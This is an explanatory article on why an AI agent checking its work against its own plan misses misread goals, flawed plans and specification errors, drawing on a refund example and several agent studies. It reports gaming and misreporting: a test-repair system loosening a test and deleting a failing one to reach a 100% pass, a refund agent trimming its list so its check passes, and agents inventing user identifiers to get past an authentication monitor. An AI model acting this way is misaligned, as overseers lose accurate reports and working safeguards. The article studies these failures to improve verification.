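# When an agent checks its work against its own plan, what failures go unseen

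## What a check against the agent's own plan compares

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses and orders actions to carry out a request. The actions may be calls to software tools, smaller tasks for other programs or the movements of a robot. An agent framework is the software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, act and check results. Many agents write a plan, work through it, and then compare what they did or produced with the plan. This comparison is a plan-consistency check. It takes little extra work because the agent already has the plan and needs no outside help. But because the agent wrote the plan, any mistake it made beforehand is already in the plan.

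Nau, a researcher in automated planning, says the field usually uses "plan" to mean a representation of future behaviour, normally a set of actions with constraints on their timing, for some agent to execute. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, defines a plan more narrowly, as a finite sequence of actions that the agent's tools can perform, each tied to the state of the world just before it. Working agents' plans are often looser than either definition. They may be a few ordinary sentences, which the agents extend or rewrite as they go.

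### From a wish to a result

A person wants something and writes a request. The agent interprets the request to work out what would count as success. It then makes a plan based on that interpretation and takes actions that produce a result. Something can go wrong at each of these steps, including when the person writes the request.

A specification error occurs before the agent starts work, when the request as written is incomplete, ambiguous or different from what the person wanted. A misread goal comes next, when the request is sound but the agent misunderstands what it says. A flawed plan is based on a correct reading but would not achieve the goal even if the agent carried it out exactly. An execution slip comes last, when the agent carries out a step differently from the plan.

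A plan-consistency check compares the plan with what comes after it. It covers the link from plan to actions, and also the link from actions to result if it uses the real result and not only the agent's log. It does not cover the three links before the plan.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to refund the customers whose November orders arrived late. The firm promises a delivery date for every order, and 60 November orders arrived after theirs. The agent plans to pull the November orders from a data source, list the late ones and refund every order on the list. At the end, it checks that it refunded every listed order.

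In a run with an execution slip, the agent lists the right 60 orders but refunds only 50 of them. The check correctly fails, because ten customers on the list did not get their money. In a run with a flawed plan, the data source omits 12 orders that the firm split into several parcels, so the agent lists only 48 orders and refunds them all. The check passes because every order on the list was refunded, even though 12 customers did not get their money.

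With a misread goal, the agent takes "late" to mean more than five days after ordering. It lists 90 orders and refunds all 90, so the check passes again. At least 30 of those refunds go to people whose parcels came on time, and the agent may also have missed customers who were owed money, such as one whose next-day delivery took three days. With a specification error, the manager wrote "late" but meant only the 40 delays that were the firm's fault. The agent refunds all 60 late orders, as instructed, including 20 the manager never meant to refund.

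| Failure | Orders listed | Orders refunded | Against the plan | Against the written request | Against what the manager wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution slip | 60 | 50 | fails | fails | fails |
| Flawed plan | 48 | 48 | passes | fails | fails |
| Misread goal | 90 | 90 | passes | fails | fails |
| Specification error | 60 | 60 | passes | passes | fails |

The results in the column for the written request depend on how the checker reads the request. If the same agent rereads it and still takes "late" to mean five days, the 90 refunds look correct and this check also misses the misread goal. The example also relies on the promised dates to settle what "late" means. If the firm had promised no dates, the word would be ambiguous, and the same 90 refunds would be closer to a specification error than to a misreading.

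Let W be the set of orders the manager wants refunded, Q the set the written request covers, G the set it covers as the agent reads it, L the set listed in the plan, and R the set actually refunded. The job is right when R = W, which is guaranteed if W = Q, Q = G, G = L and L = R. Each kind of failure breaks one of these four equalities, and the plan-consistency check tests only L = R.

"The agent refunded every listed order" tests only whether the listed orders, L, are all among the refunded orders, R, not whether L = R. An agent that refunds the 60 listed orders and ten others will therefore pass. To catch the extra ten, the check must also test whether every refunded order is on the list. Even then, if it matches order numbers but not amounts, it will miss a refund of the wrong sum.

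The result also depends on which version of the plan the agent checks against. Suppose the payment system rejects ten of the 60 refunds and the agent removes those ten orders from its list. The check then passes, with 50 orders listed and 50 refunded, because the execution error has become an error in the plan. A failed check doesn't guarantee a good repair either. If an agent misreads "late", lists 90 orders and refunds 70, it will fail its check, and the obvious remedy is to pay the other 20, even though the list is wrong.

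### Monitoring the action, the plan and the goal

Research on AI planning dealt with a version of this problem long before language models, usually starting from a formal description of the task. *Classical Planning* (Russell, 2010), a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, describes tasks this way. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. The goal is a list of conditions, and a plan solves the problem if it ends in a state where all of them are true.

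One of the chapter's examples is a plan for changing a flat tyre: take the flat off the axle, take the spare out of the boot, and put the spare on the axle. The plan would work if nothing else changed, but the world may change while the agent carries it out, so planning researchers added execution monitoring. *Automated Planning*, Hahsler's lecture slides on the textbook's next chapter, divides this monitoring into three levels. In action monitoring, the agent checks before each action that the action's preconditions hold. In plan monitoring, it checks that the whole remaining plan will still succeed. In goal monitoring, it checks whether a better set of goals has become available.

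If someone steals the spare before the work begins, an agent using action monitoring still takes the flat off, because that step requires only that the flat tyre be on the axle. It discovers the theft when it goes to the boot for the spare. An agent using plan monitoring sees beforehand that the second step is impossible, so it leaves the flat on. Lascarides's *Planning and acting in the real world* makes the same comparison in general terms. Action monitoring continues until something fails, whereas plan monitoring checks the preconditions of all the remaining steps and can also take advantage of a lucky change that makes the rest of the plan easier.

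Plan monitoring goes further than checking finished work against a plan, because it can reject a plan that no longer leads to the goal. It sometimes catches faults of the same sort as the missing split parcels. Hahsler lists wrong models of the world, with missing preconditions, effects or facts, among the reasons plans fail, and offers monitoring and replanning as the response. In one exercise in the textbook chapter, a monkey must push a box into place to reach some bananas, and a simple description of pushing leaves out that objects that are too heavy won't move. If the box is too heavy, a monkey that checks it after pushing will see that it hasn't moved and know that something is wrong.

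The refund agent gets no such signal, because every payment goes through and every observation matches what the agent expected. The textbook's planner also works under a closed-world assumption, so it counts any fact missing from the state description as false. An agent that treats its data source this way assumes that an order missing from the data was not late. A monitor that predicts the rest of the plan from the same data also misses that order.

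Goal monitoring can miss a misread goal because it has a different purpose. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) point out that some changes in the world affect an agent's goals but fall outside the scope of plan monitors, for instance when the agent ought to switch to another goal that is waiting. Their monitors test whether a goal is still worth achieving, using the explanation that led the agent to adopt it. If the manager cancelled the refunds halfway through the run, goal monitoring should detect the change. But it checks the agent's own version of the goal. An agent that misread the goal could still judge "Refund everything that took more than five days" worth achieving from the first payment to the last.

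Recording the reasons for a goal could help an agent catch the specification error. An agent that had recorded that the refunds were due because the firm was making good its own mistakes might notice that a snowstorm, rather than the firm, had delayed 20 of the parcels. However, Dannenhauer and colleagues are describing goals that an agent sets for itself, for its own reasons. The manager gave the refund agent only an instruction, without the reason for it.

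### Verification and validation

Engineers make nearly the same distinction with the terms "verification" and "validation." NASA's *Product Verification*, a section of its systems engineering handbook, ties verification to the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation to the question "Was the right end product realized?" Verification compares the product with an approved set of requirements, while validation compares it with what customers and users expect, under realistic conditions and, where possible, with its intended users operating it.

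A product can pass verification and still fail validation. NASA's *Product Validation* describes this as a common and expensive problem that can force a redesign or even end a project. It recommends describing clearly and early how people will use the system, and consulting them often during design. NASA also notes that engineers can validate models in each phase of development, before the product is finished. In the refund example, that would mean showing the manager the list before issuing any refunds.

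By this standard, a plan-consistency check is a weak form of verification because the agent checks its work against a document it wrote itself. NASA often lets developers verify their own products, but they do so against requirements that others have approved. The runs with 48 and 90 refunds would both fail against such requirements. Only the run with 60 refunds would pass, and it takes validation to find that 20 of those were unwanted.

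Sources define verification and validation differently. *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988), a teaching module from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, warns that usage is confusing. It defines validation as evaluating finished software for failures and for compliance with its requirements, which NASA would largely call verification. But its definition of verification, comparing the product of one phase with the requirements that the previous phase established, fits the agent's case well. Developers check the specification against the requirements, the design against the specification, and the code against the design, each time taking the earlier document as given. According to course notes from BYU, they can make all these comparisons and still build the wrong product. An agent that checks only its actions against its plan makes the equivalent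 of the comparison between code and design, and omits the other two.

Making that last comparison more rigorous does not help with the earlier ones. Collofello reports an argument by the software-testing theorist William Howden that nobody can prove a program correct in an absolute sense. A proof can show only that one description of a product is equivalent to another. If the first description does not reflect what the user expects, the proof does not show whether the user will be satisfied.

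Dantas and colleagues find the same limit in work on language-model agents, where they call specification the bottleneck. They report results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate a planning task from ordinary language into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced well-formed output 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations meant the same as the original task. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. These models are old and the rates will have changed. The gap between GPT-4o's two figures still matters, because a planner or proof checker will accept a well-formed translation of the wrong task without reporting an error.

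### Before, during and after execution

A plan-consistency check cannot run before execution starts, because there are no actions to compare with the plan. At that stage, the plan itself can be checked against the request, a second data source, a safety rule or another reference. During execution, each action can be compared with the plan just before it happens. Afterwards, the full record is available for comparison. The agent itself, a separate verifier or a gate that blocks further progress may do the checking. These categories come from Meiklejohn (2026), *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*.

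Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six after it; the other nine check at no fixed point. An early check can prevent harm entirely, but it needs a complete plan, and most methods in this group work only on fixed workflows defined in advance. A check during execution works with plans that change but covers only the next step or few steps, and a check on the finished record comes too late to prevent harm.

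The timing of the check affects how easily refund errors can be fixed. A manager who reads the list of 90 before payment can correct the misreading without losing any money. Comparing each payment with the list before sending it will stop a refund to an order that isn't listed. The ten refunds that the agent forgot become visible only at the end of the run, but they are still easy to issue then, whereas money sent to the wrong customers is harder to get back.

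Another weakness of checking actions one at a time is that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely. Dantas and colleagues regard this as the most important empirical finding in their survey. In one study of agents that handle transactions under written policies, monitors blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When a monitor blocked one route, the agents tried another, in some cases inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication step. This is a single study, and a system called Agent-C did better by replacing forbidden actions with permitted ones instead of just blocking them. With Agent-C, the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion score also rose, though only from 66.1% to 70.6%.

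## Execution slips and the checks that catch them

A plan-consistency check is designed to find execution slips, and agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for tasks in a simulated household, on websites and in software projects, and then carry them out. The models used ReAct, a loop in which the model chooses one action, reads the result and chooses the next. Each model could see its plan but was not forced to follow it. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions and counted the plan as followed if all the steps it could match appeared in order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

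On three of the four benchmarks, the agents followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the fourth, a set of website tasks called WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68%. They followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

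Some of these departures were harmless. An agent that finds a mug on the table has good reason to skip the step of searching the cupboards, but the program would count this as a broken plan. It is also hard to judge whether a run followed its plan. Two people who labelled 100 of the household runs agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the program agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

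Software can prevent some departures from the plan by controlling which step comes next. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on the household tasks rose from 48% to 84% when the software split the plan into subgoals and gave them to the model one at a time. It reached 92% when the software ran several candidate plans and picked the best result, though that method also gets more attempts at each task. But completing a plan does not guarantee success. In another version, where the agent could revise the rest of its plan after each step, all three models completed every planned step in the household tasks but solved only 55% to 66% of them, so a check that every step was complete would have passed every run, including the failures.

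### Comparing each action with its expected result

ReAct uses a lot of compute because the model must reread the task and the history before every action. Choosing several actions at once and carrying them out as a batch takes less compute, but the later actions then rest on guesses about how the earlier ones will turn out. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) adds a check to the batch method called expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV).

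With EOCV, the model proposes up to five actions in one call and writes a short prediction of what will happen after each. The software carries out the first action and compares its prediction with the resulting observation. If the two agree, the software goes on to the next action. If they don't, it discards the remaining actions and prompts the model for a new batch, starting from the latest observation.

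For text, the comparison uses an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. If **e** is the vector for the expected result and **o** the vector for the observed one, the score is their cosine similarity:

cos(**e**, **o**) = (**e** · **o**) / (|**e**| |**o**|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The batch continues only if the score is above a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.6. When the environment returns a picture, a vision-language model checks whether it fits the prediction.

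In one example, an agent tries to put a glass cup in an oven and predicts, "You move the glass cup to the oven." The environment replies that the cup can't go there because the oven isn't open. An agent working in unchecked batches still turns on the empty oven, waits, and then looks at it. The agent with EOCV had also planned to turn on the oven and wait, but the failed prediction stops the batch, so the agent opens the oven and tries again.

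Zhu and colleagues compared the three ways of working on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (science experiments described in text) and EB-Habitat (household tasks that the agent sees in pictures). The table gives average scores out of 100 across two or three models per benchmark. The figures in brackets are price-weighted token costs relative to working one action at a time.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
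|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.81 (1.00) | 89.37 (1.00) | 66.94 (1.00) |
| Batches without checks | 83.58 (0.57) | 82.56 (0.41) | 56.56 (0.38) |
| Batches with EOCV | 88.56 (0.65) | 88.87 (0.69) | 67.77 (0.71) |

Unchecked batches lose five to ten points. EOCV recovers nearly all of that loss and costs 29% to 35% less than single actions. It did not measurably outperform an agent that takes one action at a time; across 28 matched comparisons, the average difference was 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43). This is expected, because an agent that reads every result before acting again will usually notice a closed oven by itself. The experiment therefore shows that an explicit check can replace much of that reading at lower cost.

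The predictions also catch slips that produce no error message. Zhu and colleagues compared EOCV with a simpler system that replans only when the environment reports a failed action. EOCV scored 3.73 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.21 points higher on ScienceWorld, with one model tested on each.

However, EOCV leaves much of what the agent does unchecked, because it skips the prediction for actions that gather information. An agent that opens a drawer to see what is inside can't usefully predict what it will find. On average, information-gathering actions made up 64% of actions on the text benchmarks and 59% on EB-Habitat. Skipping these predictions seems to do little harm in these settings. In one test on ALFWorld, adding them raised token use by about 60% and left the score unchanged.

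The comparison is more reliable for text than for pictures. Two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of predictions and observations from each benchmark, and the text comparison agreed with them almost every time. On EB-Habitat, the vision-language model was right in 202 of the 232 cases where the action had failed, but in only 44 of the 68 where it had succeeded. These counts match the published precision and recall exactly if every failed action was a true mismatch and every successful action a true match. In that case, the model missed 30 failures and raised 24 false alarms. A false alarm only causes some extra replanning. A missed failure lets the batch continue, though a later check may still catch the problem.

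The text benchmarks are also an easy case because their environments reply in short stock sentences. Two refund confirmations that differ only in the amount could get a high similarity score, so an agent paying refunds would need to compare the amounts directly.

An action the agent never takes has no prediction to compare with an outcome. When the refund agent issues only 50 of its 60 refunds, each of the 50 goes through as predicted, so EOCV finds no mismatch and does not stop. Finding the other ten requires comparing the finished work with the whole list.

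Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match between prediction and result does not show that the agent's strategy is right. They also point out that the check comes after the action, so replanning can change later steps but can't undo an irreversible one.

### Checking after a group of actions

An earlier system, *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), placed its checks further apart. The model wrote its plan as Python code divided into subgoals. Each subgoal ends with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. In a task to put clean lettuce on a dining table, for example, one assertion tests whether the agent is holding the lettuce after the step that should pick it up.

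When an assertion fails, the system reports where the agent is, what it is holding and its last three interactions with the environment. The model then rewrites the plan and chooses where to resume. In the lettuce example, the original plan had the agent clean the lettuce without going to a sink. Under the new plan, the agent goes to the sink first, and it resumes from the third step instead of starting over.

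With GPT-3, AdaPlanner solved 92% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62% for ReAct. Zhu and colleagues reran AdaPlanner on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that EOCV scored higher on the same tasks and used fewer tokens. Assertions can only check information in a form that code can read, so they can't check a picture directly.

In the lettuce and oven examples, both agents followed their plans, but each plan had left out a step, so these are not pure execution slips. The checks exposed the missing step only because the next action visibly failed. The refund plan that leaves out 12 late orders never produces such a failure.

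When an agent works with an outside system, a check can also query that system directly after each action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks of this kind that return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is for systems that take time to show a change. A payment database might not list a refund until a minute after accepting it, and an agent that treats the missing entry as a failure could pay the customer twice. The paper warns that overly strict checks can trigger such needless retries, while incomplete ones can mistake partial success for complete success.

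### Acceptance checks written with the plan

In the systems above, one model both plans and acts. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a framework in which a stronger model plans and a cheaper one carries out the steps. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 to plan and GPT-4o-mini to carry out the steps, both now old models. Because the model doing the work did not write the plan, the results are only indirect evidence about an agent checking itself.

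The planner breaks the task into subtasks and specifies which depend on the results of others. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds acceptance checks. Some checks are short Python programs that test the output's type, format or correctness. Others are plain-language criteria that a model applies to the output. The planner writes all the checks without access to the benchmark's own tests.

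A second model then works on one subtask at a time. It receives only the instruction and the results that the subtask needs, not the original task. The verifier runs every check on the model's output, and the subtask fails if any check fails. The model then gets the error message or a written explanation and tries again. If it runs out of attempts (three by default), the planner receives a record of what happened and writes a new plan, and the work restarts from the beginning. The default limit is five such rounds.

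Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on questions that require searching several news articles (MultiHopRAG), programming tasks (HumanEval and BigCodeBench-Hard), primary-school maths problems (GSM8K) and competition maths problems (Olympiads). They compared it with each model working alone, with a planning framework that had no checks, and with the same framework plus a generic check, in which a model judges each output against the subtask's instruction. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method got right.

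| Method | MultiHopRAG | HumanEval | BigCodeBench-Hard | GSM8K | Olympiads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 61.2 | 81.1 | 27.0 | 90.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4 | 90.2 | 36.5 | 91.8 | 40.8 |
| Planning, no checks | 67.0 | 78.9 | 28.4 | 57.2 | 21.4 |
| Planning, generic check | 77.6 | 89.0 | 28.4 | 87.0 | 29.0 |
| VeriMAP | 78.2 | 93.9 | 40.5 | 93.6 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP did best on all five benchmarks. Its lead over the planning framework without checks is large, especially in maths. Its lead over GPT-4.1 alone is often small: 0.4 points on Olympiads and four points, or three of the 74 tasks, on BigCodeBench-Hard. With other planners, VeriMAP sometimes did worse than the planner model alone. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the MultiHopRAG questions correctly alone but only 64.6% as VeriMAP's planner.

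One of the Olympiads problems shows how a good acceptance check works. It asks whether there is a value of x that never solves this equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

Solving for a gives a fraction:

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4)

The denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, so the model doing the work gave both as answers. Only 2 is correct, because the numerator is also zero at −2. If you put −2 into the original equation, all the terms cancel, so −2 is a solution for every a.

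The generic check accepted both values because both make the denominator zero. VeriMAP's planner had written a Python check that substituted each proposed value into the original equation. This check rejected −2, and the model corrected its answer on the next attempt. The Python check caught the error because it did not rely on the earlier step. That step had passed its own check because the step required only values that make the denominator zero.

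### Wrong results that pass and correct ones that fail

Xu and colleagues also counted false passes and false alarms, but they do not state the denominators for their percentages. If a false-pass rate of 55% is a share of all tasks, the checks may have missed nearly every wrong answer, but if it is a share of wrong answers only, the checks caught almost half of them.

One way to check whether accuracy and false passes are both shares of all tasks is to add them. If they are, the total can't exceed 100%, because a false pass is by definition a wrong answer. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures.

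| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy (%) | False passes (%) | False alarms (%) | Accuracy plus false passes (%) | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG | VeriMAP | 78.2 | 21.2 | 4.8 | 99.4 | 97% |
| MultiHopRAG | Generic check | 77.6 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 96.4 | 84% |
| HumanEval | VeriMAP | 93.9 | 2.1 | 18.6 | 96.1 | 35% |
| HumanEval | Generic check | 89.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 102.5 | not possible to calculate |
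| BigCodeBench-Hard | VeriMAP | 40.5 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 63.5 | 39% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Generic check | 28.4 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100% |
| GSM8K | VeriMAP | 93.6 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 100% |
| GSM8K | Generic check | 87.0 | 12.8 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 98% |
| Olympiads | VeriMAP | 41.2 | 55.4 | 1.0 | 96.6 | 94% |
| Olympiads | Generic check | 29.0 | 65.4 | 1.4 | 94.4 | 92% |

The total stays within 100% on nine of the ten rows and comes very close to it on several. BigCodeBench-Hard gives stronger evidence because it has only 74 test tasks. VeriMAP got 30 right and 44 wrong. Its false-pass rate of 22.97% is 17 out of 74 but matches no whole number out of 44, so the figures are almost certainly shares of all tasks.

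The exception is the generic check on HumanEval, where the total is 102.5%. The accuracy and the error counts may come from different sets of answers. An earlier version of the paper, Xu, Mitra and colleagues' *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), describes the results as averages of three runs. The HumanEval error rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 164, so the counts probably leave some tasks out. The 35% for VeriMAP on that benchmark is only a rough estimate.

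By this calculation, VeriMAP's checks accepted about 94% of the wrong answers on Olympiads and 39% on BigCodeBench-Hard. The generic check accepted nearly the same share of wrong answers on Olympiads. The published false-pass rates there, 55.4% for VeriMAP and 65.4% for the generic check, differ mainly because VeriMAP produced fewer wrong answers. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic check accepted every answer, so VeriMAP's clear improvement is in programming, where the planner mostly wrote Python checks.

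VeriMAP's stricter programming checks also rejected 16 of the 30 correct answers on BigCodeBench-Hard. Of the 31 answers that passed, only 14 (45%) were correct, barely better than the 41% among all answers. A pass on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

These figures seem to describe final answers, after all retries, so they probably understate what the checks did earlier. The system retries until an answer passes or the attempts run out, so the errors left at the end are mostly ones the checks can't detect. When Xu and colleagues ran VeriMAP without replanning, its accuracy on Olympiads fell from 41.2% to 32.0%. Rejections by the checks must therefore have led to many better answers, even though the checks accepted most of the wrong answers that remained.

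The table does not separate execution slips from flawed plans, so readers cannot use it to work out what share of slips an acceptance check catches. A false pass might mean that the model made an error in a subtask and the check missed it, or that the model followed a bad plan exactly. The problem about x and a involves some of both, since the model followed an incomplete instruction.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tests whether agents' tests can tell working code from broken code. In one task, the broken version of a mail-handling function does nothing except return 0. GPT-5.4 wrote a test that used messages the program had already seen and checked that the function returned 0, so the broken version passed too. A check like this would pass a step that the agent had never carried out.

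*VerifierBench* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. An agent wrote a check that listed the permitted actions but omitted one the task allowed, a read-only query for a dispute's history. The check then rejected all nine valid solutions used to test it. The agent had tried the check beforehand, but its trials omitted the same query, and it ran out of budget before confirming that the check would accept a complete, valid solution.

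### Changing the check instead of the work

Even a check that detects a slip is of little use if the agent can then change the check. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, studied a system that tests the screens of a large business application. It finds features to test, writes and runs the tests, and repairs those that fail, without human help. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days of operation, covering ten groups of tests.

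Seven of the ten groups ended with every remaining test passing. In one of those seven, a test originally required a value to be exactly 5. On the fourth repair attempt, the system changed the test to accept almost any value except zero or no value, so it would pass if the application returned 4 or 400. In another group, the system repeatedly failed to repair a test of page navigation and deleted it on the seventh retry. With that test gone, the final report showed that 100% of the tests had passed.

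If these two groups don't count as successes, the rate falls from 70% to 50%. Lee attributes both groups to the signal that guided the repairs. The system could observe whether a test passed but had no record of what the test was meant to establish, so loosening the test and fixing the real problem produced the same signal.

This is a small study of one system and one application, and Lee alone classified the results. The system's job included repairing tests, so it had permission to edit them, and some failing tests do need changing. Its situation differs from that of an agent that rewrites the acceptance checks for its own work. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a framework for coding agents, offers some second-hand support for a wider pattern. It describes disabling or deleting tests to get a pass as well documented, and cites a proposal to stop agents from changing tests at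 all.

The refund agent does much the same when it removes ten rejected payments from its list and then checks its work against the shorter list. VeriMAP offers some protection because the planner writes the checks without input from the model doing the work, which gets feedback when a check fails. But after repeated failures, the planner is told which checks failed and writes a new plan with new checks, so it could replace a correct strict check with a looser one.

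Lee recommends that a person approve any change that alters what a test requires or reduces the number of tests. Spotting a weaker condition may take judgement, but counting the tests before and after the repair would have revealed the deleted navigation test.

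## Flawed plans carried out correctly

Even a strict check that nobody has loosened can pass work that doesn't meet the request, because the plan itself may be wrong. The argument has three premises:

1. The verdict of a plan-consistency check depends only on the plan and the work.
2. When an agent carries out a flawed plan exactly, its work matches the plan.
3. The check passes any work that matches the plan.

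So the check passes the work, and the flaw goes unreported.

Comparing the work with the plan more carefully doesn't reveal a flaw in the plan. Suppose the refund agent lists 48 late orders and refunds all 48, but 60 orders were actually late. The check gives the same result as it would if only 48 had been late, because it compares the same two lists. A stronger model might compare the lists more reliably, but neither list shows how many orders were late.

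The third premise is true by definition, but the first two have exceptions. Some flawed plans break down when the agent tries to follow them, and in some checks the agent looks at more than the plan and the work.

### Flaws that stop the work and flaws that don't

In the textbook's terms, a plan is invalid if it includes an action whose preconditions aren't met when its turn comes, or if it ends without reaching the goal. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, found three causes of these failures in plans written by language models. Sometimes no step provides a condition that a later action or the goal needs. Sometimes a step provides the condition too late, as when a plan stacks a block before picking it up. Sometimes one step provides the condition but another undoes it before it is needed.

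A problem that affects a later action usually makes that action fail, so the agent notices, as with the lettuce. But every action can succeed when the problem affects only the goal, as in the refund plan, where no other step depends on the 12 missing payments.

Real tools can also accept an action that should have failed. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, give the example of an agent that has to calculate monthly returns for the S&P 500 share index. The file lists all the companies for a given date in one cell, separated by commas, but the agent expects a more common layout. This mistaken assumption can lead to two outcomes. In one, the agent keeps rewriting its code until it runs out of attempts and returns nothing, which alerts people to the problem. In the other, the code reads only the first company in each cell and produces a normal-looking table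 that follows one share instead of the whole index, so nobody is alerted.

Predicting the result of each step, as EOCV does, doesn't remove the problem, because the predictions usually rest on the same assumptions as the plan. A prediction helps more if it uses separate information, such as a count of late parcels from the delivery company.

The other exception is a check in which the agent rereads the request. For example, the agent might finish by looking for late orders that it hasn't refunded. This is more than a plan-consistency check because it compares the refunds with the goal (G = R) as well as the list (L = R). The agent can find the 12 missing orders this way, but only if it uses a different data source from the one that omitted them.

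### Following the plan and fixing the bug

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents receive good and bad plans, using 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported problems in real software. The agents used SWE-agent, a framework whose instructions contain a four-phase plan: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that shows the bug (reproduction), change the code (patch) and test the change (validation).

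The framework supplied this plan and did not enforce it, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents that write their own plans. Its advantage is that the researchers could alter the plan deliberately. They compared eight settings:

- the standard plan
- no plan
- the plan without reproduction
- the plan without validation
- the plan with the project's existing tests added at the start and end
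- the plan with a summary of the changes added at the end
- the plan with patching before reproduction
- the standard plan with a reminder every five steps

The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, which newer models have since overtaken. Most of the results come from 497 issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with another 31 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro.

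The study measures compliance in three ways. Phase compliance, P, is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run. Order compliance, O, is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Phase fidelity, F, is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together, so it falls when the agent does something outside the plan. The overall score is their geometric mean:

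compliance = (P × O × F)^(1/3)

In one run that did not fix the bug, the agent started reproduction at step 1, navigation at step 5, patching at step 8 and validation at step 10. All four phases appear, so P = 1. Three of them (reproduction, patching and validation) first appear in the planned order, so O = 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, F = 1 and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

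The score reflects which phases the agent carried out and in what order, but not how well it did them. An agent that writes a faulty test and then trusts it can still score a perfect 1.

Under the standard plan, the link between compliance and success varied by model. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the problem (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely when it failed, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.285). It often skipped reproduction on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, so its compliance partly reflected problem difficulty.

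The link was weaker still when the plan lacked a phase or put the phases in a different order. This table gives the average compliance score, measured against the altered plan, for runs that solved the problem and runs that did not.

| Model | No reproduction: solved / unsolved | No validation: solved / unsolved | Patch before reproduction: solved / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.78 |
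| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.71 / 0.49 |
| Devstral-small | 0.80 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

For three of the four models, the averages differ by no more than 0.05, and with validation removed they are almost identical. You could learn very little about whether one of these agents had fixed the bug from how closely it had followed its plan. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, at least partly because many of its runs ended early after it repeatedly wrote tool commands in the wrong format. Those runs scored low on compliance and failed.

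Removing the whole plan lowered every model's success rate, though only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which worked in much the same way without it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. For example, GPT-5 mini relied on validation to find and correct its bad patches, and its success rate fell sharply when the plan omitted that phase. An agent that follows such a plan exactly will pass a plan-consistency check without running the test that might have exposed its mistake.

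Agents did not always follow the altered plans. When the plan put patching first, Devstral-small often still wrote its reproduction test before the patch. A plan-consistency check would report this as an error, although writing the test first may well have suited the task better.

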